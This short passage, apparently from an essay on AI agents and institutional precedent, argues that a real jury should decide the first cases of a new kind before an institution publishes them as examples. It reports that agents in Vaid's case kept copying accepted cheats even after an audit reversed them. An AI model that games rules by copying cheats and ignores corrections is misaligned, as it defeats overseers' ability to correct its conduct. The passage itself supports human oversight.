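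For a new kind of case, a check every three months may come too late. Vaid's agents kept copying accepted cheats even after an audit had reversed the decision to accept them. If agents copy an institution's authoritative examples in the same way, a mistaken prediction could shape a lot of conduct before a jury corrects it. A real jury should therefore decide the first cases of a new kind before the institution publishes any of them as an example.
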